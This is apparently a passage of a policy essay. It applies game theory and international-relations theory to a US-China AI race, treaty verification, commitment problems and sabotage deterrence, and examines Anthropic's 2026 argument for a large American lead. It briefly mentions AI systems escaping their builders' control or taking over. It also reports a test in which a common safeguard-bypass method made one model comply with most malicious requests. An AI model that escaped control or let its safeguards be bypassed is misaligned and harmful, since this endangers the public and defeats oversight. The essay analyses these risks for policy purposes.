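The United States would need a sudden jump in AI capabilities to make its present lead decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If progress stays gradual, China's lag of six to nine months is closer to one or two levels than to fifteen.

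Supporters of racing reply that AI will speed up AI research. Each generation of systems would help build the next one faster, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months could then grow into a very large capability gap before the follower has time to catch up. This is the strongest argument for a decisive lead, but it holds only if the gains from automated research do not diminish quickly and the leader remains in control of systems that improve faster than its engineers can study them.

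The leader would also have to protect its lead from theft and sabotage. Security specialists grade AI companies on five levels, and a company at the highest level can withstand the most determined operations of a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that companies were generally at level 2 or 3 in 2025. A follower that stole a model's weights (its trained parameters) could erase much of the lead if it had enough chips and skill to run and improve the model. The follower might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

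The effect of an AI lead on deterrence is harder to judge. AI could help a state find its rival's submarines and missiles, or attack the rival's command systems too quickly for a response. But military strength depends partly on having many weapons, which take time to build. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how electricity and other general-purpose technologies affected armies, doubt that countries can turn AI into military dominance quickly. Even a lead that isn't decisive can be dangerous, because a government that merely suspects that a rival can locate its nuclear forces may put them on higher alert, which makes an accidental war more likely.

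A decisive lead is still possible, but a few months would be enough only if research accelerated sharply, the leader kept its models safe from theft, and its new capabilities were effective against a rival's nuclear forces. A president who thinks all three conditions are likely to be met has good reason to refuse any treaty that narrows the lead, while one who thinks this unlikely can treat China's gains from a treaty much as governments treat a trading partner's gains from trade.

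### Is the race worth winning?

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, and conclude that a race to build it would be self-defeating. They argue that China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. If they could steal its results, the United States would not keep its lead, but secrecy strong enough to prevent theft would make an attack more tempting.

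A winner that avoided war could still lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower the country that built it, though they do not estimate how likely a loss of control is. If such power requires a very sudden jump in capability, engineers would have little time to develop ways to control the system. A government that did keep control would have enough power to override courts, elections and every other check on it.

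They infer from these dangers that each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, which makes the situation a stag hunt. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1 and restraint against a racing rival at 0. By the same calculation as for the earlier stag hunt, restraint is better once *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, exceeds 1/9 (about 11%). A treaty could then be worthwhile even if inspectors were very unreliable.

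Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a stag hunt, but they build it in steps from a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the payoffs at each step and the smallest *p* at which restraint is at least as good as racing.

| Version of the game | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Smallest *p* for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | none |
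| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | none |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

The risks of a race include takeover by AI with goals of its own, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a chain of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a slow transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions directly addresses only the risk of takeover. Racing also leaves less time for that work. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

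The table shows a weakness in how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their case. In the third row, racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better if it doesn't. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the final step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could reduce the remaining risks and the danger of war. A sceptic can reply that these benefits arrive only if cooperation works, which is the point in dispute.

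Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case from their own premises. They argue that racing endangers the winner too, but they lower the payoffs for this danger only when both sides race. If a country that races alone also faces some of these dangers, its payoff in the third row should fall from 3 to, say, 2. That change makes the game a stag hunt, with a smallest *p* of one half, even without a bonus for cooperation. They warn readers against relying on the exact numbers, but the order of the payoffs determines which game the states are playing.

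These results still hold when states care somewhat about the gap. With Snidal's *r*, the weight a state gives to its rival's payoff, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final game remains a stag hunt until *r* reaches 0.4, and Katzke and Futerman's game remains one until *r* reaches 0.8.

An example in *The Manhattan Trap* makes a much weaker case for restraint than the paper's payoff table does. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. A government that puts its own survival first would therefore build. It would hold back only if a treaty brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. With the payoffs in the table, it would hold back even if that chance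 were almost 89%.

The two answers differ because a country that builds alone has a 90% chance of success in the example, while racing alone is worth only 2 out of 10 in the table. Katzke and Futerman can fairly reply that the example includes the risk of losing control but not the risks of war and tyranny at home. If those risks raised the danger of building to 40%, the United States could also tolerate a 40% chance of a Chinese project. The quality of verification the leader needs therefore depends on how dangerous it believes its own success would be.

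Governments may not share that belief. President Trump's remark about winning suggests that he gives it little weight. Concentrated power would endanger the public and the institutions that lose power, but the officials who decide whether to race may expect to benefit from it. China's leaders face no competitive national elections, so they may see this danger as an advantage. An argument about American democracy gives Beijing no reason to prefer mutual restraint.

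Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any rival is certain to race whatever happens, and do not say whether a state should race against one that is. They warn that a country which starts racing may provoke the race it fears. In 2025 they concluded that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment at the frontier, free movement of researchers between countries, and the many models that anyone could download. That evidence is weaker in late 2026, after the American president rejected a slowdown and his government restricted Chinese access to rented computing power. However, Chinese companies still publish some of their best models, which a state racing for sole control of AI would probably not allow.

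### Close races and safety

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition affects precautions. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, as the American government does in the example above.

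Suppose that both teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower prefers to overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*:

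| Lead (Δ) | Disaster risk at *e* = 0.4 | Disaster risk at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.5% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 60% |

These results show that a smaller lead makes the leader less careful, and that the effect depends on enmity. If neither side minded the other's victory, both would take full precautions however close the race was. The results are not forecasts, since nobody can measure Δ or *e* on this scale. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins everything, so even a tiny advantage in speed is worth a large sacrifice in safety.

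Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams at *e* = 1, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of one half and the risk is 50%. If each knows both capabilities, the average risk rises to 67%. But a known lead of more than 0.5 brings the risk below 50%, because the leader can be careful and still win. Leads that large occur only a quarter of the time.

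In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model races in which better performance raises a country's chance of winning, rather than assuming that the slightest lead guarantees victory. A race is more decisive if small differences in performance change that chance a great deal. They compare races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. Publishing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because competitors cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close, but have less reason to do so if they learn they are far apart.

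This result depends on how decisive the race is, much as the earlier one depends on enmity. If a lead of several months gives little power over a rival, neither government gains much by cutting safety to win, even when the two are close. If it gives a great deal, a treaty that narrows the American lead has a drawback besides China's relative gain. If the treaty collapsed, the two countries would resume the race closer together than before, with stronger reasons to cut safety. The leader therefore has to consider how the treaty might end as well as its effects while it lasts.

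## Power transition and promises that cannot be kept

A treaty could also disappoint the leader even if both sides kept to it. Once the follower caught up, it could ask for better terms, and the leader would have less power to refuse. A power transition is a period in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the dominant one, and scholars have argued for decades about how dangerous these periods are.

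### Is parity dangerous?

A. F. K. Organski set out power-transition theory in *World Politics* (1958) and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their theory, states form a hierarchy, and the dominant state shapes the rules of trade and diplomacy to suit itself and its friends. A rising state that had no part in writing these rules may want to change them, but it would be foolish to fight while it is weak. War is therefore most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as powerful as the dominant state. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) traces great wars to a division of benefits that still reflects the last great war even though power has shifted.

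Balance-of-power theorists expect parity to be safer, because an equal rival restrains a state that might otherwise make large demands. Quincy Wright thought a world of two powers would be very unstable unless they were nearly equal or hard for each other to reach.

Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) explains why both views are plausible. A state that grows weaker is more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more. In his model, the risk of war depends on the gap between each side's share of the benefits and what it could expect to win by force. Suppose the leader holds 90% of the benefits and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% by fighting. A follower with a 15% chance of winning expects only 5% from a conflict, so it keeps the 10% it has. At a 50% chance it expects 40%, and has good reason to challenge the leader. If the two shared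 the benefits equally, parity would be safe, but a leader with a 90% chance of winning would be tempted to fight.

Statistical studies disagree about whether an even distribution of power makes war less likely. In Powell's survey, Siverson and Tennefoss found that it does, while Kim and Moul found the opposite. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that an even distribution went with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Other researchers found no significant relation, and Mansfield found war least likely when power was distributed either very evenly or very unevenly. This disagreement is unsurprising if Powell's model is right, because a study that measures only power leaves out how the states divide the benefits.

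Power is also hard to measure. Researchers usually combine figures such as population, energy use, steel output and military spending, which would largely miss a lead in AI. In *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, Moul (2009) theorized that parity encourages war because nobody can measure power precisely. Estimates of China's lag in AI range from four to nine months, which leaves similar room for disagreement. Satisfaction is even harder to observe. Researchers often infer it from whether a state's alliances resemble those of the dominant state, but alliances are a poor guide to what a government wants. If researchers instead call a state dissatisfied because it went to war, power transition theory becomes impossible to refute.

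Historical critics go further. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found that power transitions are rare, usually peaceful, and more often the result of wars than their cause, and that hardly any state has ever been dominant enough to shape the international system to suit itself. An article in Washington Monthly (2016) reached a similar conclusion from Lebow's data on 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. Both sources rely on Lebow's work, so they are closer to one line of criticism than two.

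Near-parity in AI is therefore a weak reason to predict a war between the United States and China. Power-transition theory also does not explain why the two governments would fight if both would lose from a conflict, since they should then be able to find a settlement that each prefers.

### Why a good deal can fail

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives commitment problems as one answer to this puzzle. In a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once power has shifted.

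Suppose the leader and the follower divide one unit of some benefit in each of two periods. A conflict, which could be a war, sanctions or an all-out race, would give the winner everything in both periods. If the leader acts now, it has a 0.9 chance of winning, but it would lose 0.1 units per period from the conflict either way. Acting now is therefore worth an expected 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 units to the leader.

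If the leader waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.5, so it could expect only 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, from a conflict in the second period. The follower sets the terms in that period and offers exactly 0.4. To keep the peace, the follower can at most give up the whole unit in the first period. Even that brings the leader's total to only 1.4, so the leader acts in the first period instead of waiting.

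Conflict leaves both sides worse off. If it also reduces the follower's payoff by 0.1 per period, the follower's expected payoff from it is zero. An agreement that gave the leader 0.85 in each period would be worth 1.7 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower. The follower would gladly promise this in the first period, but the leader can foresee that in the second period the follower could offer only 0.4 and the leader would accept it.

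If the leader's chance will fall only to 0.75, the second-period offer rises to 0.65 and the best peaceful deal is worth 1.65, slightly more than acting. At 0.7, the two are worth the same. A longer future makes peace harder, because the follower can offer generous terms only while it is weak. With three periods, acting now is worth 2.4. If the leader's chance falls to 0.75 in the second period, the best peaceful deal is worth 1 + 0.65 + 0.65, or 2.3, so the leader acts.

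The result also depends on who sets the later terms. If the leader still set them in the two-period case, it could claim 0.6 even after its chance of winning had fallen to 0.5, because the follower would get only 0.4 from a conflict. Peace would then be worth 1.6 to the leader, the same as acting. A leader that expects to keep another source of bargaining power, such as control over chip supplies, can therefore tolerate a larger shift in power.

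Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept and need not expect an attack. An American president might worry about the terms a stronger China would demand on trade or Taiwan without thinking that China would ever start a war. Neither side has to misunderstand the other, since the deal in the example fails even though both know all the payoffs. Inspectors can show that the follower is keeping its promise today, but not that it will do so when it no longer needs to.

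Preventive motives have been common among great powers, though they rarely seem to cause wars alone. German leaders took great risks in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. But Fearon notes that the Germans also seem to have hoped Russia would back down, so fear of decline does not fully explain the war. In the early 1960s, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not.

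*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalised the argument. Conflict follows if power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides together could secure by conflict. In Powell's version of the preventive case, the declining state sets the terms throughout. If both sides value the future almost as much as the present and conflict destroys 20% of what they are dividing, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning leads to conflict. That threshold falls to just over 5 points if conflict destroys only 5%, and no shift is large enough if it destroys half.

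A nuclear war would destroy far more than the United States or China would lose from a shift in power, so even a rapid shift should not lead them into one. Sanctions and an all-out race seem much less destructive, so a modest expected shift can lead to either.

### When the treaty causes the shift

In the two-period example, the leader declines unless it acts. An AI treaty could reverse this, since the treaty itself might let the follower catch up. Suppose the leader would keep its 0.9 chance by refusing to sign, and "conflict" means continuing to race at a cost of 0.1 per period. Refusal is then worth 1.6 over the two periods. Signing avoids the 0.1 cost but lets the leader's chance fall to 0.5, so the treaty is worth at most 1.4. The leader can therefore prevent its decline by refusing to sign, without attacking anyone.

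Finland faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded, although both governments would have preferred to avoid the war.

States can sometimes make concessions that strengthen a rival without causing a war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where holding more territory raises a state's chance of winning a war. The states never fight if they can divide the territory finely and small transfers change the odds of winning only slightly. One side gives up a little at a time, and each concession leaves it just willing to accept peace.

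This peace may be unpleasant for the conceding side. If extra territory has a modest effect on the odds, the two states settle on a stable and fairly even division. If it has a large effect, the stronger state gradually takes all or nearly all of the territory. A leader that expects each gain in AI to produce further gains has reason to fear the second outcome, even if every step towards it is small.

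Fearon's result also fails if the odds of winning jump suddenly, as they might when an army captures the far side of a mountain range. A treaty can adjust compute in small steps, such as ten thousand chips at a time, but the effects may be less smooth. If some amount of compute would let Chinese laboratories automate most of their research, the shipment that took them past that amount would matter far more than the one before it. Powell found that small jumps are harmless as long as conflict remains destructive. If conflict destroys 20% of what is at stake, only a jump in the odds of about 25 percentage points or more is sure to cause a breakdown.

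### What the follower fears

A rising state usually has good reason to keep the peace, because it expects to be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict this, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak and rising. One possible explanation is that a rising state may expect its rise to end. Japan had reason to expect this in 1941, when the United States cut off its oil. Chinese leaders could see chip controls as a similar threat to China's rise.

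They might see a treaty that way too. If it froze each country's compute at present levels, China would give up its hope of overtaking the United States in exchange for a smaller risk of catastrophe. Its chip industry and electricity supply might keep growing while the treaty held back its AI development. Gilpin's mismatch between power and benefits would then widen every year, giving China more and more reason to leave. The United States could promise to raise the limits later, but that promise would be at least as hard to trust as China's promise to respect them.

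China has more to fear if there is no treaty and the United States pulls far ahead. The follower is then the declining state, and the leader cannot credibly promise to use its power gently. Suppose the benefits at stake are worth 1 per period for ten periods, since a decisive lead might last a long time. The follower has a 0.5 chance of stopping the leader now and will have a 0.1 chance later, and conflict lowers its payoff by 0.1 per period. Acting now is worth 10 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 4. Waiting is worth at most 1, even if the leader gives up all of the first period's benefits, because a later threat would be worth 0.1 − 0.1, or nothing. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument this way and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state completes a superintelligence.

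### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think this danger could keep the peace. They argue that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already exists. Sabotage could range from covert interference to open attack, though they think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

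If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the follower does not have to trust the leader, because it can stop a sudden leap before the balance shifts. The leader would also give up less by signing a treaty that narrows its lead, because it could not have used that lead to dominate China anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat of such action gives states leverage to demand inspections. They expect a treaty with no threat of force behind it to fail.

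The threat to attack a rival's AI project works only if each side knows what would trigger an attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is easy to recognise, AI progress may come through hundreds of small steps, none of which obviously deserves an attack. A state that waits for clear proof may act too late, and one that acts on suspicion may damage a data centre that was serving ordinary customers. Sabotage may also only delay a project if its staff and methods survive. If the sabotage cannot be done secretly, attacking a nuclear power's most valuable facilities invites retaliation, and the leading state may count on that risk to deter the attack.

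Sabotage also favours whoever moves early, since the leader's defences may improve along with its AI. Fearon showed that no peaceful division is stable if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of conflict. If whichever side attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning and conflict costs each side 0.1, attacking first is worth 0.6 to either side. No division can give both sides 0.6, so at least one would always be tempted to strike. Fearon doubted that this extreme case is common, because even in July 1914 leaders did not reason as if an attack were inevitable. But even a smaller first-strike advantage reduces the range of agreements that both sides would keep.

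Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that deterrence must be maintained. They recommend clear understandings about escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. This last measure raises the commitment problem again, because the leading state would have to stay vulnerable on purpose and each side would have to trust the other not to build defences once it could. Deterrence may make a treaty more attractive to the leading state, but it relies on some of the same promises as a treaty.

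### Making the promise credible

A rising state can reassure a declining one by giving up some of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) proves that, in a simple model, shifts in power never cause war if states can bargain freely over the sources of power as well as the benefits. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, then building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's, agreed to limits that required it to scrap 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The equivalent for China would be a limit on its compute that lasted after it had begun to catch up.

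Chadefaux also explains why this often fails. States cannot hand over knowledge or experience, although these usually need material resources to be effective, as AI research needs chips. The sources of a state's power may also be what makes it prosperous, and he doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Bargaining is harder when the rising state is less patient than the declining one, because the rising state will not make large sacrifices now for later gains. Chadefaux suspects that autocracies are more patient than democracies, which would make bargaining relatively easy between a rising China and a declining United States, but he warns that nobody can observe a government's patience directly.

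Gradual steps help because the leader keeps some of its leverage while the follower catches up. In the three-period version of the example, acting at once is worth 2.4 to the leader. If the leader's chance drops straight from 0.9 to 0.6, the best peaceful deal is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 2, and the leader refuses. If its chance instead falls to 0.82 in the second period and to 0.6 only in the third, the follower ends up just as strong, but the leader could still get 2 × 0.72, or 1.44, by acting in the second period. The follower therefore has to offer it at least that much over the last two periods. Added to the 1 from the first period, this gives the leader at least 2.44, so it accepts.

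The leader can also make reversible concessions. If leaving a broken treaty would restore the leader's chance of prevailing from 0.5 to 0.75, the follower has to offer it 0.65 instead of 0.4 in the second period, and peace again yields 1.65. Idling data centres is reversible if the leader can restart them, and so is granting short licences to rent computing power. Published methods cannot be taken back, and exported chips are hard to recover. However, a follower that sees how easily the leader could resume the race has less reason to limit itself.

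A limit on how fast the follower catches up would protect the leader even where the leader's concessions are irreversible. The follower would accept such a limit more readily if it rose on a fixed schedule, in steps small enough that after each one the leader would still prefer the treaty to resuming the race.

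## Whether cooperation needs a dominant state

Under a schedule of rising limits, someone would need to pay for the inspectors and punish violations. According to hegemonic-stability theory, only a dominant state can do this. If the theory is right, a treaty that brought China level with the United States would weaken the one country able to uphold it.

### Paying for order or imposing it

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the 1930s slump on the lack of a hegemon willing to pay to stabilise the world economy. Such a country would have bought other countries' unsold goods, kept lending abroad when private lenders withdrew, and supplied cash to banks in a panic. Britain had done much of this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States was able but unwilling to take over. Stability was a public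 good, so other countries hoped to enjoy it without paying.

Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin described a more self-interested hegemon. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), Krasner argued that a dominant state opens up world trade because open trade raises its income and makes other countries depend on it. It brings them in with loans, access to its market and sometimes force. He tested this argument on six periods since 1820, and it fitted only three. Between the world wars the United States was dominant but kept its tariffs high, and after 1960 trade stayed open while American dominance faded. Gilpin argued that the hegemon writes rules that suit it, and that weaker states obey partly out of fear and partly because they also benefit from order.

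Under an AI treaty, the dominant state Kindleberger described would carry more than its share of the burden, while the one Krasner and Gilpin described would try to shift the burden to the follower.

### How large must the leader be?

Suppose a system for monitoring the world's largest data centres is worth 100 to all countries together and costs 30. A state that receives 40% of the benefit gains 40, so it would pay the full 30 alone. If no state receives more than 25%, each gains at most 25, which is less than the cost, and a simple version of Kindleberger's theory predicts that nobody builds the system.

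Snidal objected in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group of states can replace a hegemon. If a public good costs 30 and yields benefits worth 100, two states that each receive 25% of the benefits can split the cost, so that each pays 15 and comes out 10 ahead. Neither can free ride, because the other would not pay 30 alone to gain 25. This makes their situation a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to contribute if the other does. A third state of the same size makes cooperation harder, because any two can cover the cost and each would prefer to gain 25 without paying. Snidal concluded that the decline of a hegemon could even improve cooperation and give smaller states better terms.

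A hegemon also invites free-riding. If the state with 40% is sure to pay for the system, a rival with 25% gains 25 at no cost, while the hegemon is left with 10. By Grieco's formula, the system is then worth 10 − 15*k* to the hegemon, which refuses to build it if *k* is above 2/3. Kindleberger's hegemon must therefore care little about relative gains, which makes it a poor model for the United States in its dealings with China. If the hegemon instead pays 22.5 and the rival 7.5, each gains 17.5, so a leader facing a rival has reason to insist on sharing the cost of a system it would otherwise have bought alone.

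The leader can provide some kinds of AI safety without help. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Chinese Firefox users benefit from those fixes as much as anyone, but access to the model was easier to restrict. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

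Restraint in training is different, because even a dominant state cannot slow down on its rival's behalf and so needs the rival's agreement. If the United States slowed down alone, the danger from its own systems would fall, but its lead would shrink and China could continue as before.

### Institutions and self-restraint

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepted that American dominance had helped to create the post-war rules on money, trade and oil, but denied that they would collapse as that dominance faded. Through institutions, governments learn what others are doing and share a common standard for judging it. A government that breaks one promise also finds it harder to get the next deal. Because institutions are hard to rebuild, governments may keep one that they could no longer agree to create.

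The United States and China have no such institution for AI. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that this channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because it depended on diplomats and White House staff instead of agencies with technical expertise and authority over advanced models. Keohane's argument gives Washington a reason to build a more durable arrangement while it leads, but only if it wants cooperation to continue after its lead ends.

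G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and suggests why a dominant state might restrain itself. A newly dominant state can exploit its position while it lasts, or it can practise what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, accepting limits on its own power so that other states accept rules that will still serve it after it has declined. After 1945 the United States tied itself to institutions such as NATO, in which weaker members had a voice, and this reassured them that it would neither dominate nor abandon them.

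Suppose a leader expects to decline. If it accepted no limits, it would get 75 in the first of two periods and 35 in the second, while the follower would get 15 and then 55. Common rules would spare both sides the losses from competing and give the leader 60 and the follower 40 in each period, raising the leader's total from 110 to 120 and the follower's from 70 to 80. But the follower could get 55 in the second period by abandoning the rules, which would leave the leader with a total of only 95. The leader should therefore accept the rules only if it sees at least a 60% chance that the follower will stay. An institution solves the problem if the follower would lose more from leaving it than the 15 it would gain.

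The main weakness of Ikenberry's argument as a guide to AI is that in 1945 the United States bound itself to allies that needed its protection against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union stayed outside most of these institutions, and China's position today is more like the Soviet Union's than the allies'. Ikenberry also thought that democracies make more credible promises because outsiders can watch their politics and their commitments are hard to reverse, but a change of president was enough to end the Geneva channel.

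### Anthropic's case for a large lead

In Ikenberry's account, the leading state makes concessions while it is strong. In an essay released on 14 May 2026, Anthropic recommended that the United States enlarge its lead, claiming that the prospects for engaging China on AI safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". Anthropic estimated at the time that American models were at least several months ahead. It wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it thought the United States could achieve through tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

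This is closer to Gilpin's theory than to Kindleberger's or Ikenberry's. Democracies would write the rules, their lead would attract more partners, and the larger coalition would put more pressure on Beijing. The essay does not ask the United States to accept any limit in return. Amodei's September proposal to slow development included such a limit, though he combined it with measures to hold China back.

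Anthropic assumes that a lead gives Washington leverage. China would presumably want something from a stronger United States, such as better chips, and Washington could ask for safety commitments in exchange. This works only if Washington is willing to trade. Suppose a safety commitment would leave China worse off by 4 and access to chips would leave it better off by 6. China would accept the commitment in exchange for access, but if it made the commitment and Washington still withheld the chips, it would lose 4. Anthropic wants tighter controls whether or not China cooperates on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want to keep chip controls out of the safety talks altogether.

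China also has leverage. At both the May and September summits, American negotiators pressed Beijing to relieve shortages of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products require.

Anthropic also argues that a lead gives the United States time to be careful. If American and Chinese companies were close, it says, they would be under pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports this, because in it a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared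 with 8% for American models.

A lead makes development safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which is within Anthropic's target range. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he also told them the country would not be "putting on brakes". American companies also compete with one another, and a longer lead over China would not relieve that pressure. It could also make Chinese companies less careful as they tried to catch up.

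The most doubtful assumption is that weakness would lead China to accept American terms. As the previous section explained, a rising state can wait for better terms, and chip controls give Beijing reason to suspect that safety rules have the same purpose as the controls. In a September interview with The Indian Express, technology analyst Poe Zhao expected Beijing to judge Amodei's proposal by its effect on competition as well as safety, because the proposal was also meant to preserve the American lead. Asked about Amodei's argument, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

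A large lead would also reduce what the United States could gain from an agreement, because Chinese restraint is worth most to Washington when China is close behind. With a lead of two years, an American president could demand better terms but would have less reason to offer anything in return. China might still sign because it feared an American superintelligence, but that fear could equally drive it to sabotage.

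Anthropic would profit from the policy it recommends. In its preferred scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies have almost no customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's models from cheaper imitations. People without that interest make similar arguments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants the largest possible lead together with safety agreements, and would accept "modest constraints" on American AI to get them. But Anthropic's claim that a larger lead would produce a better agreement is a plausible guess, because its essay cites no past negotiation in which that happened.

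### The May summit

Trump was in Beijing for a summit with President Xi Jinping on the day Anthropic released its essay. In an interview there, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made much the same argument as the essay. As Lawder reported for Reuters, Bessent said that staying ahead of China in AI was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. He did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. He expected the two sides to agree on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

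The talks don't show whether Bessent is right. The United States was ahead in both 2024 and 2026, so there are no talks held at parity or under a Chinese lead for comparison. The summit also took place five weeks after Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do. That announcement showed China both how capable American models had become and how vulnerable everyone's software was. Beijing could have wanted talks because of the danger, whichever country had built the model.

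The two governments described the result differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists items such as Chinese purchases of Boeing aircraft and farm products but does not mention AI. Beijing announced the dialogue on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to start talks on AI between their governments (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). Asia Society took the lack of a matching statement from Washington as a sign that Washington was less prepared. The lack of a statement is also slightly at odds with Bessent's account that American strength had brought China into talks.

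### September and November

Xi visited Washington in late September. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's statement also included the channel and a further round of talks in November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American document did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

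Trump's comments fit the theory of relative gains better than they fit Anthropic's argument. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the summit, according to CBS News. He was willing to talk to China, but he treated the lead as a reason to share as little as possible.

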